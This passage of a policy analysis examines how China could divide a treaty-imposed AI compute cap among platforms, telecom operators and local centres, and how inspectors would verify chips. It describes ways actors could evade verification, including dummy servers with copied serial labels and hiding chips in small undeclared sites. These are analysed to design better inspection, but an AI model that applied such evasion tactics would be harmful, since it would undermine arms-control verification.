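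A platform with a quota of 560 that wants to replace 100 with newer chips could destroy the old ones first and run on 460 until the new ones work, or install the new ones first and exceed its quota for a few weeks. Most companies would want a temporary allowance for the overlap, and if many of them upgraded at the same time, the country could exceed its cap. Owners would also prefer new chips that are faster at 8-bit or 4-bit work than their 16-bit ratings suggest.

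Trading between firms could correct a poor initial division. After an equal cut, local centres hold 160 but could do their present work with 75 if they reached a use rate of 80 per cent. They could sell the other 85 to the platforms, and telecom operators could sell about 52. The platforms would then hold roughly 697, almost the same as under a division by use, but they would have paid for 137 of it. If trading works, the initial division therefore mainly decides who gets paid. An equal cut followed by trading might appeal to Beijing, because indebted cities would receive money from rich companies instead of losing their chips without compensation.

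Trading may not work well. The carbon market has little trading for most of the year, and local centres might refuse to sell if they expected the price to rise. If only chips with a quota could run, foreign inspectors would also need to know about each trade. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the calculations companies use to serve customers, but leaves training uncapped to protect research. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues prioritises limiting training, so China would have to change what the allowances cover to use this market.

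### What inspectors need and what China records

The draft treaty's register would list chips and the connections between them, but not their owners. Inspectors could use it to confirm that China was within its total. To divide that total, Beijing would also need to know whether each chip belonged to Tencent, a university or someone else.

| Question | What Chinese systems record | What is missing |
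|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Centres on the NDA's platform and in MIIT's node registry; energy use of large sites | Small clusters and centres outside the platforms |
| Which chips are they? | Type and specification in MIIT's identifiers; model and card count on Shanghai's voucher forms | A national list of serial numbers and connections |
| Who owns and uses them? | Registered sellers; cloud and telecom contracts | One agreed holder per chip; a firm's private stock |
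| What are they doing? | Workload and utilisation; task logs for some subsidised users | Whether a job is training, and its total FLOP |

MIIT's nodes could supply part of what is missing. Under the official construction plan, they collect data from sellers, trading platforms, the systems that connect centres, and applications, and send all of it to the national node. This should make it possible to trace a rented job from the buyer to the chips. But the plan is for a market, so it does not mention serial numbers or chips that a company keeps for its own use. In the example, the record needed for a division by use could omit most of the private platforms' chips.

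The draft's definition of a cluster would also cover more sites than its best-known threshold suggests. A group of chips counts if it exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Fourteen of Nvidia's H20s have enough memory to count, although their peak rate equals that of only about two H100s. A group of 106 H20s would be just under the limit on computing power but have almost eight times the memory limit. A Chinese register based on PFLOPS alone would leave out many clusters that the treaty covered.

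Even the simplest inspection requires records. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) separate checks on a chip's location, user and use, and rate site visits as highly effective and paper trails as weak. But inspectors can't confirm that the right chips are present unless they know which chips should be there. American export files show what suppliers have shipped over the years, which may differ greatly from what a building contains now.

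Serial numbers are not proof either. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged smuggling scheme involving people at Supermicro, in which the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels after the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors would therefore have to test whether the machines worked. A less intrusive method measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers in known places. Because a signal cannot travel faster than light, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. This method could show that a chip had left Ulanqab, but not who was renting it.

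Undeclared chips are much harder to find at smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites and other methods can find most sites of about 10,000 H100e, which draw around 10 MW and need distinctive cooling equipment. A site of 1,000 H100e has coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The estimate for large sites comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also expects inspectors to know about large clusters but warns of small secret ones.

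A domestic quota would give companies a new reason to build such sites. After an equal cut, the platforms in the example would have 140,000 H100e that they could no longer use legally, which they could hide in 140 sites of 1,000 H100e each. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million chips to China but don't name the companies that own them, so foreign governments would have little to check a Chinese register against.

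Records of use need to be credible to people who distrust the record keeper. Many AI companies already scan their customers' requests for forbidden uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that they could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but would find it much harder to prove to outsiders that they were scanning everything. China Telecom and Alibaba would have the same difficulty proving that their logs were complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, still only a schematic design, that would tap a cluster's network traffic and keep evidence for later checks in a way that both governments could trust.

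Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. The two governments have barely begun to discuss such questions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how their November understanding on military AI will work.

### Fewer sites, larger operators

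Until better devices exist, inspectors would have to visit sites in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes site inspections as ready for use now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Suppose that after an equal cut the local centres' 160,000 H100e are spread over sites of 500 each, and the telecom operators' 240,000 over sites of 10,000 each. Quarterly inspections would then require 1,280 visits a year to the local centres but only 96 to the operators, which have 50% more computing power.

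Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would therefore push countries to concentrate their chips in fewer places. A country could not spread its chips over so many places that inspectors cannot monitor them, and the treaty's technical body could order it to consolidate further. As an example of sufficient access, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

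Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, but the host would gain a lot. A city that moved its accelerators to a China Telecom campus would depend on the company for power, repairs and connections. When the chips wore out, the city could buy new ones to install on the campus or rent the operator's, and many cities would probably rent. The operators might gradually take over the hardware while the formal division still showed a share for local centres. Alibaba and Tencent would gain in the same way if Beijing allowed them to host other owners' chips.

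China could keep some smaller centres open by limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. They could still answer text queries, but could not exchange enough data to join a large training run elsewhere. This would fit the Chinese academy's idea of leaving inference to smaller centres. Inspectors would still have to visit to check that nobody had added another cable.

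### The most likely combination

Given China's existing institutions, the most likely combination is shares based on holdings for the large firms, a reserve for state priorities, and case-by-case approval of new chips. Provinces would handle small owners and much of the inspection. In the example, reserving 200 and dividing the rest in proportion to holdings would give platforms 448, operators 192, local centres 128 and laboratories 32. Beijing would then probably lend part of the reserve to platforms, because their 36 per cent loss would badly damage China's leading AI developers.

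China is more likely to base its first division of the allowance on chip holdings than on use, because officials could count chips within months but would need at least a year of trustworthy logs to measure use. They could switch to use later, as the carbon market did when it began allocating allowances to the new industries by output instead of past emissions. China is also likely to hold back a reserve, because the NDRC already keeps one for energy-intensive national projects. Approval of new chips is the easiest part to imagine, given the H200 decisions.

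This judgement is uncertain. Provincial quotas have a much longer history than shares for technology firms, and the central government knows how to punish governors who miss their targets. If a treaty required cuts within a few months, the leadership might well assign them to provinces first and settle the companies' shares later. The H200 approvals were slow and took nothing away from anyone, so they are weak evidence that the same offices could make Alibaba switch off a third of its chips.

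The reserve might also be hard to use, because the national platform could schedule only 7 per cent of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. Setting aside a reserve in an NDRC document would not help a university that had no way to use the compute. MIIT prefers market-led sharing, which is also evidence that trading would have a larger role than this combination gives it.

Two decisions would make the outcome easier to predict. If Beijing required private companies to register the chips they use themselves, with serial numbers, it would have the main tool it needs to give shares directly to firms. If it added a compute target to the yearly assessment of provincial leaders, provincial quotas would become the more likely outcome.
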